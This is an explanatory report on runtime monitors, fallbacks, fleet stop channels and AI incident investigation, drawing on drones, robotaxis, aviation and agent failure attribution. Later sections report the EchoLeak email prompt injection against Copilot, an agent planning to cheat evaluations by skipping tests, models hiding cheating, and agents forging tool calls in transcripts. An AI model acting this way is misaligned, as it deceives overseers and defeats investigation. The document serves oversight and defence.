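1. The AI controller calculates a command, such as a descent at 2 metres a second.
2. A monitor, simpler than the controller, checks the command and the drone's state against fixed limits, using inputs that engineers trust.
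3. While the limits hold, a switch passes the AI's commands to the motors. When the monitor detects that the drone is about to break a limit, the switch disconnects the AI.
4. The fallback controller climbs and hovers. It cannot deliver parcels, but engineers can verify it.

The arrangement builds on Simplex, a design that Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1990s. Simplex lets designers use an unproven complex controller as long as the machine stays in states from which a simple, proven controller can recover it.

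The switch must therefore act before the drone reaches the limit. If the drone must never go below 40 metres between landing sites, an alarm at 40 metres is too late. Suppose the monitor and switch need 0.5 seconds, the pull-up takes 3 seconds and the altimeter may be wrong by 2 metres. At a descent of 2 metres a second, the drone loses up to 7 metres before it levels out, so the switch has to act at 49 metres (40 + 7 + 2). At 6 metres a second, it has to act at 63 metres. A fixed threshold of 49 metres would be too low for the fast descent, and one of 63 metres would interrupt slow descents unnecessarily. A better design has the monitor recalculate the threshold from the current rate of descent.

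Fenn and colleagues point out that when to switch away from the AI can itself be a safety requirement. Engineers may discover where the AI performs badly only while developing it, under a less rigorous process than the monitor requires.

### Why the monitor needs more assurance than the AI

Civil aviation grades the rigour of development from level A, the strictest, to level E. According to Fenn and colleagues, current practice lets a conventional complex function meet only level C if its monitor and fallback meet level A. The monitor has to meet the stricter level because it is the last defence. If the AI does something dangerous once in 1,000 hours and the target is one catastrophe in a billion hours, the monitor, switch and fallback must fail in no more than one in a million of those cases.

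Shared inputs can invalidate this calculation. If 1 per cent of the AI's failures have a cause that also stops the monitor from detecting them, a catastrophe occurs about once in 100,000 hours, which is 10,000 times the target rate. Improving the rest of the monitor will not lower the catastrophe rate. On the 737 MAX, for example, a monitor that read the same airflow sensor as MCAS would have detected no fault.

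Software can create the same weakness. Engineers often crop and normalise camera images before a vision model receives them, and giving the monitor the same processed images saves work. Fenn and colleagues warn that the processing code then needs as much assurance as the monitor, because an error in it affects both the model and the monitor.

Separate sensors avoid this but may be worse than the main system's. The developers of model-centred assurance, a rival design, argue that the monitor should share the main system's sensors because they will always be better than its own. This is reasonable for a car, where a cheap second sensor may miss a cyclist whom the main cameras detect. The argument is much weaker for the drone's height, which a second altimeter can measure well.

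Fenn and colleagues also doubt that learned functions can meet the existing rules. The AI itself would have to reach at least level C, and the monitor would have to catch all of the AI's failure conditions in all operating conditions. There is no widely accepted way to establish a learned model's failure rate, so engineers could not yet justify the "once in 1,000 hours" assumed above.

### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

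Runtime assurance has nevertheless worked well in aircraft. In 2014 the US Air Force began equipping F-16 fighters with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System. The complex controller here is a human pilot. The system continually predicts the path of an automatic recovery and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up hard. In 2016 a student pilot passed out in a tight turn, and the system pulled the aircraft out of the dive that followed. By the early 2020s, its developers credited it with saving at least ten pilots.

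That record counts rescues, so it does not give the system's failure rate. The task also suits the method unusually well, because the ground does not move, the map exists beforehand and pulling up is almost always right. The designers ranked not impeding the pilot above preventing collisions, because pilots would not have accepted a system that kept interrupting them. They could let the system take over late because they could predict the recovery accurately.

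No single manoeuvre is almost always right for a driverless taxi at a blocked junction. Stopping is usually safe for its passengers but may block an ambulance, so companies keep people available to help.

### How many remote operators a fleet needs

If 1,000 vehicles each need one minute of help an hour, that is 1,000 minutes of work an hour, enough to keep about 17 operators busy. A tenfold surge in requests would require about 167 operators.

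Seventeen operators are too few even on an ordinary day, because requests arrive unevenly. If they arrive at random and handling times vary around a minute, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of 2.7 minutes with 17 operators and about 6 seconds with 20.

Those 20 operators would not cope with the surge. Each car now needs help after every six minutes of driving, but the operators can answer only 20 cars a minute, so each car in a fleet of 1,000 gets help once every 50 minutes. A car would spend 6 of those minutes driving, 1 with an operator and about 43 waiting. The company could keep another 147 people on standby, but reducing the number of requests, or taking cars off the road before the queue forms, would usually be cheaper.

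### The San Francisco power cut

Requests to remote agents surged on 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes sends a remote agent a request to confirm that it may go, and waits for the answer. The times below come from Waymo's (2026) answers to a state regulator and from the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (2026), which wrote on behalf of itself and the city's emergency services.

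| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first signals go dark |
| About 14:20 | Firefighters arriving at the substation have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 15:00 | Waymo begins to call cars back because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 17:00 | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal and replies slow down |
| After 17:14 | A disabled Waymo car blocks an ambulance, which arrives 40 minutes late |
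| 17:43 | A dispatcher calls Waymo about a car blocking a fire crew and is still on hold ten minutes later |
| 17:55 | Waymo suspends its service |
| 18:00–20:00 | The city's reports of problems with driverless cars reach their peak |

During the outage, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer that counted as needing outside help, and in over 96 per cent of cases the car eventually drove on by itself. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reports at least 63 cases in which someone had to retrieve the car. The figure of 1,593 overstates the problem because it includes some ordinary traffic delays. The city's count of 42 incidents, compared with 6 on the previous Saturday, probably understates it because staff had more urgent work than filing reports.

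The average workload does not explain the backlog. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. If 7,000 crossings had each produced a one-minute request, spread evenly over 11 hours, they would have kept only about 11 agents busy. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide for more than 3,000 vehicles. It has not disclosed how many were on duty that night, and at a city hearing in March it declined to give the ratio of operators to vehicles.

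Waymo attributes the backlog to a "concentrated spike" in requests. Requests also go only to agents with the right certification, so fewer than 70 people may have been able to answer. For both reasons, average staffing is a poor guide to capacity in an emergency.

The cars were following a version of "pause unless safety is shown", which works well for one car at one junction. But the power cut led hundreds of cars to request help from the same pool of agents, while the stopped cars added to the congestion. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, some robotaxis were blocking others, so operators may have needed to free them in a particular order. Remote assistance that handles each car separately is badly suited to doing this.

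Waymo's emergency hotline also became overloaded. City dispatchers called it 31 times, for a total of 2 hours and 36 minutes, and one call lasted 53 minutes. In an earlier emergency, in June 2025, dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls without getting an effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text from the mayor.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals. It can also mark a region as having a power cut, so that cars there send fewer requests. The second change probably matters more because it shortens the queue of requests. Neither change guarantees that the fleet would cope with an earthquake, which might also cut communications and block roads. Koopman argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should demand proof that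 companies can handle an earthquake.

In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether driverless cars may use public roads, and the Public Utilities Commission regulates the passenger service. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announces rules that require companies to answer emergency services within 30 seconds. Local emergency officials can also close an area to driverless cars, and companies must direct their fleets to leave it within two minutes. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*, the emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026. The 30-second rule addresses the hotline directly, but the two-minute rule is less certain to work because a car in gridlock may be unable to leave, however quickly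 the company directs it to.

Waymo had applied to the California Public Utilities Commission to carry passengers in more of the state, and in May 2026 commission staff asked how the company would protect riders during disruptions. The *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved the application in August. San Diego's transit agency had objected that stalled cars might block its trolleys, citing the power cut. Staff replied that the DMV was responsible for safe operation on the road. The DMV had approved the larger area in November 2025, a month before the power cut.

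### When the remote answer is wrong

Remote operators can respond promptly and still be wrong. Koopman reports that in January 2024 a Waymo car drove through a red light on a remote operator's mistaken command, and a moped rider with a green light fell. In Austin in January 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a remote agent a query about whether the bus had active signals. The NTSB found that the agent, who was in Michigan, replied "No" and that the car then passed the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, and nobody was hurt.

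Markey's report raises the possibility that the agent lacked an American driving licence or had a slow connection. The first is less likely, because Waymo's agents without American licences work in the Philippines and this agent worked elsewhere.

All seven companies assured Markey's office that their software would ignore dangerous advice. That protection works when the car has better information than the operator, for example when a cyclist enters the operator's suggested path. It is much weaker when the car requested help because its software could not resolve the situation. The company could then require a second operator to agree before the car moves, although that would double the operators' work during a surge in requests.

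### Opposite orders over Überlingen

A machine and a person can also give orders that are sensible alone but fatal when combined. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a Boeing cargo aircraft were converging at the same height near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a device that coordinates with the same device in nearby aircraft to tell one crew to climb and the other to descend.

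About 43 seconds before the collision, an air traffic controller in Zurich, who was covering two workstations alone, told the Russian crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS instructed them to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

Either plan would probably have kept the aircraft apart if both crews had followed it. The controller's screen did not show the TCAS instructions, and German investigators found the international rules on TCAS incomplete and partly contradictory. Two Japanese airliners had nearly collided in January 2001 after similarly conflicting instructions from a controller and TCAS.

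In 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, clarified that pilots must follow a TCAS instruction even if it contradicts the controller, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a crew reports such an instruction, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the crew reports that the conflict is over.

The rule gives priority in the last seconds of an encounter to the device, which updates its information about once a second and coordinates both aircraft. The air traffic controller keeps authority over the earlier decisions that should prevent such an encounter. A company with both an onboard guard and a control room needs a similar rule, and the control room needs to know when the guard has acted. If the drone's fallback controller commands a climb at the same moment as an order to land arrives, the climb should take priority.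 Once the drone is hovering safely, the control room should be able to order a landing.

### Rollback, recall and suspension

Vehicles that run the same model share its flaws, so stopping one leaves the danger in the others. Measures for a whole fleet differ in who can order them and in what can go wrong.

| Measure | Who can order it | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback to an earlier version | The developer or operator | The earlier version may have the same fault |
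| Recall for repair or withdrawal | The manufacturer, the US road safety agency NHTSA for cars, or the European Commission for general-purpose models | The repair may not work |
| Limits on place, speed, weather or fleet size | The operator, or the DMV in California | Someone has to know which conditions are dangerous |
| Suspension | The operator, or the authority that issued its permit | Vehicles on the road still need somewhere safe to go |

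Rollback is the fastest mitigation if an update caused the fault. In April 2025, OpenAI began withdrawing a GPT-4o update three days after releasing it, because the model had started flattering users too much. Rollback would not have helped Waymo during the power cut, because its cars had requested such confirmations since the early days of the service.

Rollback also works only if the affected machines can receive it. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update of July 2024 after 78 minutes, but many computers that had already crashed could not download the correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand. The company should have tested that each computer could recover without the new software before sending the update to all of them. A developer that publishes a model for download has even less control, because it cannot withdraw other people's copies.

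A recall of a car's software is often an update that owners or operators have already received. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo car in Georgia failed to stop properly for a school bus. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo updated its software on 17 November and announced the recall in December. Waymo believed the cars now handled school buses better than human drivers, and refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts.

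Texas officials had by then counted at least 19 illegal passes of stopped school buses since the start of the school year, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). More followed in January. These incidents show that a company's announcement of a repair is weak evidence that the danger has gone. The update may still have helped, but judging that would require knowing how many stopped buses the cars met before and after it. A temporary limit on driving near schools at the start and end of the day would have contained the risk while someone checked whether the update worked.

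Suspension is the most certain way to prevent further harm, but it also removes the system's benefits. Before the rules of April 2026, permits gave the DMV rather blunt control. It can now limit a fleet's size, area or speed, which makes it easier to act on incomplete evidence, because a mistaken limit costs the company less than a mistaken suspension. For example, the DMV could halve the number of cars in a district until the company proves that it can answer a surge of requests.

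### The costs of an outside stop channel

A channel for stopping a system from outside creates its own hazards, including false stops. A mistaken signal to one car delays a few drivers by a few minutes, but the same signal to 800 cars could reproduce the gridlock of December 2025. A command to the whole fleet should therefore require stronger evidence than a command to one vehicle, and perhaps a second person's approval. Operators can also stop the fleet in groups, which limits the damage if the order was a mistake.

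Even a correct order to stop can be unsafe to carry out on the spot, because a car that halts in a fast lane or on a tram track may cause the collision that the order was meant to prevent. The order should therefore bring the system to a state that is safe in the current conditions. A car might pull into a parking space, for example, and a drone might hover. A Waymo tool lets a specially trained human agent prompt a stopped car to creep onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles an hour. As of February 2026, nobody had used it outside training.

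A stop channel also gives attackers a new way to access the system. MLex's *US Senator Markey probes autonomous vehicle companies about remote operators* (2026) quotes the senator's warning that hostile actors could seize an overseas centre and gain "driver-like control of thousands of vehicles". The harm they could do depends on which commands the centre can send. Waymo's agents can give advice but cannot steer, whereas Tesla told Markey's office that its operators can drive a car at up to 10 miles an hour. An attacker who could only send stop commands could still block a city's streets, but could not steer cars into people.

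*Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher et al., 2020) advises designers to weigh the benefit of extra safeguards against the complexity and openings for attack they add. Encryption, strict limits on what each account can do and a log of every command reduce the risk of attack. The vehicle's collision avoidance should stay active whatever commands the remote centre sends.

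The designer must also decide what happens when the channel fails. If a car stops immediately whenever it loses contact, anyone who jams the signal can stop the fleet, but if it carries on as normal, jamming prevents the operator from stopping it. As a compromise, a Waymo car without a stable connection drives on only until it finds a safe place to pull over. The drone could likewise continue to the nearest landing site, provided its battery and separate height guard still work.

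A mechanism for stopping a software agent should act on something the model does not control. A message telling the agent to stop works only if the model follows it, and the model may be the part that has failed. Revoking the agent's passwords and cutting its network connection do not depend on the model's response. These steps can still leave a half-finished change in a database, so the operator needs a tested way to undo it.

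## Root-cause analysis: records, investigators and access

Once the drone is hovering safely or the coding agent no longer has its passwords, the operator has time to find out what went wrong. But rushing to restore service can destroy the evidence. Restarting the drone's computer erases whatever was in its memory, and if the developer deletes the old model, nobody can run it again.

### From preserved evidence to a tested repair

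Suppose the drone's height guard made it climb just before it reached the power line. A sound investigation of the descent has six steps:

1. Preserve the evidence. Staff copy the images, the logs and the exact software versions before anyone restarts the drone.
2. Rebuild the sequence. They put everything the drone sensed, planned and did on one timeline, correcting for clocks that disagree.
3. Separate the trigger from the contributing causes. The trigger set off the failure, and here it was the bright sky behind the wire. Contributing causes made the failure possible or worse, such as the gap in the training images and the delivery targets that left no time for tests.
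4. Test the explanation by replaying the event with one factor changed.
5. Choose the repair.
6. Check that the repair works.

The fourth step is the easiest to skip, because investigators can mistake a plausible story for an explanation. Suppose the vision model misses the wire in 45 of 100 recorded approaches, but in only 3 of the same 100 after engineers darken the sky in the images. The brightness of the sky then probably matters. The engineers should also alter something irrelevant, such as the colour of the roofs, to check whether any edit to the images would have changed the result.

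Some failures can't be explained by a single change. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. If engineers had added each change to the old model separately, they might have found all of them harmless. Removing each change separately from the faulty version is a better test, but it fails if two changes are each enough to cause the problem.

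The repair does not have to address the trigger. The company cannot control how bright the sky is, but it can retrain the model, raise the minimum height and require tests with thin wires before every release.

Checking the repair in normal service is slow. If the old model flew too close to a wire about once in 500 flights, the new one needs about 1,500 flights without doing so before the company can be 95 per cent confident that it is better (0.998¹⁵⁰⁰ is about 0.05). Replaying recorded approaches is much quicker, but the engineers have to keep some recordings out of the retraining for this test, because the model may have learned only the particular images it was retrained on.

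| Step | The system | The operator | An outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve | Saves a snapshot when an alarm sounds | Copies logs and stops routine deletion | Keeps its own records, such as a resident's video |
| Rebuild | Supplies readings and times | Adds what staff saw and decided | Compares the operator's account with other records |
| Separate causes | May suggest a trigger | Knows the design history | Can ask about budgets, targets and regulation |
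| Test | Runs again under changed conditions | Replays the event with the original model | Repeats the test, if it can run the model |
| Choose | May propose a change | Decides and pays | Recommends a change or, if it is a regulator, may order one |
| Check | Runs on preserved cases | Tests before release and watches afterwards | Tests on cases that the operator has not seen |

### The records an investigator needs

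Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, link each possible cause of an incident to the records that could confirm it. Their framework borrows from methods that aviation uses to study human error, and sorts causes into three groups:

- System factors come from development. They include the training data, the learning method, the developer's standing instructions to the model (the system prompt) and the code that connects the model to its tools (the scaffolding).
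- Contextual factors come from the situation, such as an unclear task, a broken tool or a web page with malicious text.
- Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. The term describes visible behaviour and does not assume a human-like mind.

Ezell and colleagues apply the framework to EchoLeak, a weakness that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. Hidden instructions in an email could make Copilot reveal confidential data without any action by the user. The email was a contextual factor, and the scaffolding's failure to filter it was a system factor. The cognitive error is uncertain. Copilot may have mistaken the hidden text for a user request, or recognised it as malicious and complied anyway. These errors probably need different fixes, but the public advisories do not include the logs that could distinguish them.

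Investigators can use the framework to generate hypotheses but not to test them. In practice, it is useful as a list of records to keep. The table lists the main records that Ezell and colleagues recommend, and the human decisions that someone investigating a whole organisation also needs to know about.

| Record | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Complete inputs, including the system prompt and every page or email the agent read | Did a planted instruction or a missing fact set off the failure? |
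| Model version, settings and log of recent changes | Did an update introduce the fault, and can anyone replay the event? |
| Tool calls, with the responses and errors | What did the agent do, and did a tool fail? |
| Permissions, and how the agent got them | Did someone grant too much access, or did the agent find its own way in? |
| Alerts, approvals and other human decisions, with times | Who could have stopped the agent, and what did they know? |

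In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) propose also recording, for each action, the evidence the system used, its uncertainty at the time and the rule that authorised the action. If the rule isn't recorded, an investigator who finds a wrongly paid refund cannot tell whether the rule was bad or the system ignored a good one.

Many of these records do not last long. In 2025 Anthropic normally kept inputs and outputs for 30 days, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the developer stored nothing by default. If a harm surfaces after six weeks, investigators may therefore have no logs to examine. Longer storage reduces privacy, because logs contain users' messages and personal data. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer where incidents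 are more likely or more serious, for example when an agent can spend a user's money. Incident reports could contain redacted logs, while investigators get the full versions on request.

A complete record is still weak evidence if the system under investigation can write to it. Rein (2026) argues in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that investigators should treat a suspect system's transcripts as untrusted and protect the recording tools as security-critical equipment. MINT's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) reports that the August 2026 on-site investigation at OpenAI found successfully forged tool calls in at least 96 transcripts.

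Investigators can check an agent's transcript against a second record that the agent cannot alter, such as a database's log of its own changes. If the transcript includes a backup before a deletion and the database's log does not, the investigator knows to doubt the transcript. Locking the transcript against later changes helps less, because it also preserves any false entries.

### Whether a model's own explanation is evidence

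A model's explanation of its conduct is evidence, but its value depends heavily on when the model produced it. Reasoning written before the model acted can reveal a plan. Ezell and colleagues cite an OpenAI agent whose written reasoning included a plan to cheat in an evaluation by skipping the tests of its code.

Innocent-looking reasoning is much harder to interpret. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, and justified their choices without mentioning the pattern. Training that penalises a model for reasoning about cheating can make the problem worse by leading the model to hide the behaviour, according to Ezell and colleagues. An investigator who finds innocent-looking reasoning therefore needs to know whether the developer trained the model to write it.

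A model's explanations after the event are even weaker evidence. In a new session, the model has no memory of the incident and can only interpret the log, as any other reader would. If investigators ask in the original session instead, the model has the full context, but Khullar and colleagues' experiments on self-review suggested that models tend to judge their own actions leniently there.

An AI system's explanation of its own behavior is most useful as a hypothesis to test. Suppose a coding agent deletes some files and explains that it was following instructions in an email. Investigators can replay the session 20 times with the email and 20 times without it. If the agent deletes the files in 15 runs with the email and 14 without it, the explanation is probably wrong.

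### Finding the agent and the step

Many companies now divide a task among several agents, so someone investigating a failure first has to find out which agent made the decisive mistake, and when. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) introduced the first widely used test of whether AI can do this. Its dataset, Who&When, contains failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, labelled with the responsible agent and the decisive step. The best method tested identified the right agent in 53.5 per cent of cases but the right step in only 14.2 per cent.

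The step that caused a failure is harder to find than the agent responsible, because one agent may act many times in a run. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the target as the earliest step whose error ultimately causes the failure. A method can therefore name the right agent but pick the wrong one of its actions.

Newer methods do considerably better. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) removes irrelevant details from the log before a model reads it, and its best combination found the right agent in 72.3 per cent of cases and the right step in 50 per cent. *ASCon* (2026), a model built for this task, reached 81.6 per cent for agents and 63.9 per cent for steps on its main test. That test was not Who&When, so how much methods have improved since 2025 is uncertain. Even at 63.9 per cent, an engineer who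 changes only the step the method names will change the wrong one more than a third of the time.

Some studies, including *DeFA* (2026), also count an answer as correct if it falls within one or three steps of the label. This is reasonable if a person will read that part of the log anyway, but too generous if software will make the repair automatically.

The labels may not identify causes. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that nobody can tell a cause from a coincidence just by reading a finished transcript. It cites an earlier study of 150 runs, which found that agents often failed to verify their work in successful runs too. If agents skipped a check in 60 per cent of failed runs and 55 per cent of successful ones, for example, the label "skipped a check" would accurately describe most failures but explain few of them.

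Labelled tests can also reward a shortcut. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a finding that always naming the last step as the decisive one would score between 67 and 96 per cent on existing tests. The same method did little better than chance on failures where a replay could confirm the decisive step.

### Scoring a diagnosis by replay

Replay does not require labels. *CausalFlow* (2026) replaces one step of a failed run, reruns all the later steps and checks whether the run now succeeds. It identifies a step as responsible if at least one of several replacements makes the run succeed.

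Luck can distort such a test, because an agent that failed once may succeed on a second try without correction. On one dataset that Canale and Soulis cite, reruns without guidance repaired 6.9 per cent of failures. If each rerun has a 7 per cent chance of succeeding by luck and engineers try five replacements at every step, at least one replacement will appear to work at about 30 per cent of steps (1 − 0.93⁵). In a run of 20 steps, they would blame about six steps even if none of them mattered.

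One way to allow for luck is to compare many outcomes instead of looking for a single success. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reruns an agent's step many times and measures how far the distribution of outcomes shifts. It can also divide responsibility among steps that interact, although its validation used artificial cases with known answers.

Canale and Soulis compare each proposed correction with a placebo, which is the agent's original action. Their agents work in the simulated back office of an online retailer, where they pay refunds, handle product recalls and correct stock records. A diagnosing model reads a failed run and chooses one step and one replacement action. Five times, the software restores the exact state before that step, carries out the replacement and lets the original agent continue alone. It then does the same with the original action. The score is the difference between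 the two success rates. If the run succeeds four times out of five with the replacement and once with the original action, the score is 80 − 20 = 60 points.

The best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, averaged 51.3 points on 62 failures, including five that no model could repair. GPT-6 Astra came eighth and Claude Fable 5.1 twelfth. The ranking means little because no difference between models was statistically reliable after correction for the number of comparisons, and the Claude models ran below their highest reasoning setting. The shortcut of choosing the last step did not work here, and forcing a strong model to use it lowered its score by 17.1 points.

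A repair can succeed without revealing what caused the failure. Suppose an agent misreads the refund policy at step 10 and pays the wrong amount at step 50. Correcting the payment fixes that run but does not reveal the misreading, which will recur with the next customer. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that the action their score rewards may not be the earliest cause. They also excluded failures that a restart alone often fixed. Their simulated shop can return to any earlier state, but a real company cannot unsend an email or undo a bank transfer, so its investigators need a realistic copy of its email and payment tools.

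Models that were good at diagnosing failures were not necessarily good at preventing them. Five models also supervised runs as they happened, with one chance to replace an irreversible action. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at diagnosing finished runs but was the weakest of the five supervisors, scoring 14.5 points lower at supervision than at diagnosis on the same runs. An operator that chooses a monitor based on how well it performed in past investigations could therefore choose a poor one.

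### Uber in Tempe: from the driver to the company

Investigators can use a replay to identify the action to change, but not to learn why a company chose to operate its system that way. The NTSB had to establish both after a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. The car's safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over when necessary, had been looking at a phone.

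The board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data:

| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | The sensors detect Herzberg, but the software does not identify a pedestrian |
| Next 4 seconds | The software switches between labels such as "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and discards the record of past movement each time |
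| 1.2 seconds | The software recognises that a collision is imminent, but delays hard braking for one second |
| 0.2 seconds | The car sounds an alert and begins to slow down |
| Impact | The car is travelling at 39 miles an hour (63 km/h) |

Uber had built in the one-second delay to avoid needless emergency stops, and relied on the driver to act in the meantime. It had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had fitted to the car. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with that braking active, and the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them.

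The NTSB then examined the company. Uber had reduced the crew of its test cars from two people to one. Cameras recorded the drivers, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. The division had no safety plan and no dedicated safety manager.

The board still named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed as contributing causes Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor supervision of drivers and lack of measures against complacency, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited weak oversight by Arizona and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

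The contributing causes matter more for prevention than the probable cause. If Uber had only dismissed the driver, the next one would have been alone in a car with the same software and the same monotonous task. The NTSB therefore recommended that Uber complete a safety management system, a set of company-wide procedures for finding and controlling risks. "Probable cause" is arguably still the wrong label for the driver's lapse, which Uber should have expected because people who watch a machine that rarely fails tend to stop paying attention. Only the driver was held criminally responsible, pleading guilty to endangerment in 2023.

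### Cruise: a wrong diagnosis and a failed disclosure

Cruise itself commissioned an investigation into the crash of 2 October 2023, in which one of its driverless cars dragged a pedestrian beneath it. The law firm Quinn Emanuel reported to the boards of Cruise and its owner, General Motors, in January 2024. The engineering firm Exponent did the technical analysis.

Exponent found that the car had detected the collision but misclassified it as a side impact. The car therefore tried to pull over, dragging the woman about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles an hour (12 km/h). One of the car's cameras had her legs in view throughout, but the software did not classify or track them. Investigators needed the raw video because relying on the car's own label for the crash would have misled them.

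Cruise had that video within hours. When its staff met officials the next day, more than 100 employees already knew about the dragging. The staff did not mention it because they planned to let officials see it in the video. According to Quinn Emanuel, poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing that part clearly. California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

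Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 people and collected more than 200,000 documents. The firm criticised poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that the evidence established an intention to deceive. In November 2024, however, Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. Its written report to the road safety agency, NHTSA, had left out the dragging. The admission is a reason to treat a hired firm's findings about intent with caution, though it does not refute everything in Quinn Emanuel's account, which covered much more than that report.

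### Engineers, hired firms and no-blame boards

The operator's engineers should nearly always start the investigation, because they can preserve evidence and replay the event the same day. They also know which changes went into the latest version. But they are less likely to question their own managers' decisions, such as Uber's decision to put one person in each car, and may treat the investigation as finished once they have found a fault in the code. Ezell and colleagues add that developers have little incentive to publish some of their findings and may not use the best available methods.

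A hired firm can interview managers and read their messages, as Quinn Emanuel did. But the client defines the question and usually decides what to publish. If the client hires a law firm, legal privilege can also let it keep some communications secret. Cruise and General Motors published Quinn Emanuel's report only after Cruise had lost its permits and its chief executive, when they had a strong reason to appear open.

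An independent safety board, such as the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), chooses its own questions. The NTSB can compel evidence, so it does not need an invitation from the companies involved. It investigates to prevent accidents and does not determine blame or liability. US law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages, so witnesses have less reason to stay silent. The companies may supply specialists to help establish the facts, but lawyers and insurers cannot take part, and the companies have no role in the board's analysis.

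In a no-blame investigation, the board asks which changes would prevent a repeat and leaves punishment and compensation to others. The board can still criticize those involved, as Uber's case illustrates. A court or regulator can conduct its own inquiry in parallel, which addresses a concern critics may have that companies will escape responsibility.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is slow, and it can only recommend changes. It took 20 months to publish its findings on the 2018 Uber self-driving car crash in Tempe, Arizona, which is longer than many AI models remain in use. A similar board for AI would need to issue early findings. It would also need to take its own copy of the model and logs at the start of an investigation, so that it can answer later questions without relying on what the developer chose to keep.

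No such board for AI exists in the United States. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI have called for one, according to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*. Their proposed federal body could compel documents and testimony, examine the systems involved and bring in outside experts. To protect developers, investigations would open only after defined triggers, be limited to the incident and keep certain information confidential. The proposal would give investigators access but would not fix the shortage of experts, so the body would probably have to borrow staff from research groups and companies at first.

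### METR's proposal for outside investigators

METR published a more detailed plan for investigating AI misbehaviour, *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*, on 28 July 2026. METR's earlier risk report on four companies had documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, companies would record such incidents systematically under the plan and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them closely.

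Investigators would first establish the extent and character of the misbehaviour:

- Which models took part, under what conditions and with which safeguards active?
- How did the agent's reasoning change during the incident?
- Did the agent try to deceive people, and did copies of the model work together?
- Would the agent have done something worse in other circumstances?

Investigators would then ask whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour, whether it had emerged suddenly, and whether the developer's planned countermeasures would reliably remove its causes.

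METR asks for access that goes well beyond reading transcripts. Investigators would run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. They would also interview staff and use AI classifiers to search the training data for similar episodes. For the most thorough investigations, METR also wants ablations, in which the developer trains a model without part of the data and compares its behaviour with the original's. Investigators might find that 2 per cent of training episodes rewarded cheating, but only an ablation could establish whether those episodes caused the later misconduct.

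Ablations also require more computing power than any other request, because they can involve retraining a leading model. Developers could repeat only the last stage of training or use a smaller model, though either might fail to reproduce the behaviour. A reasonable compromise is to start with replays and reserve ablations for cases where the proposed repair depends on a disputed claim about training.

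Another objection is that investigations are slow. METR accepts that a full one could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower early investigations to establish basic facts. A company would still have to decide whether to keep using the model while the investigation is under way, when it has the least information.

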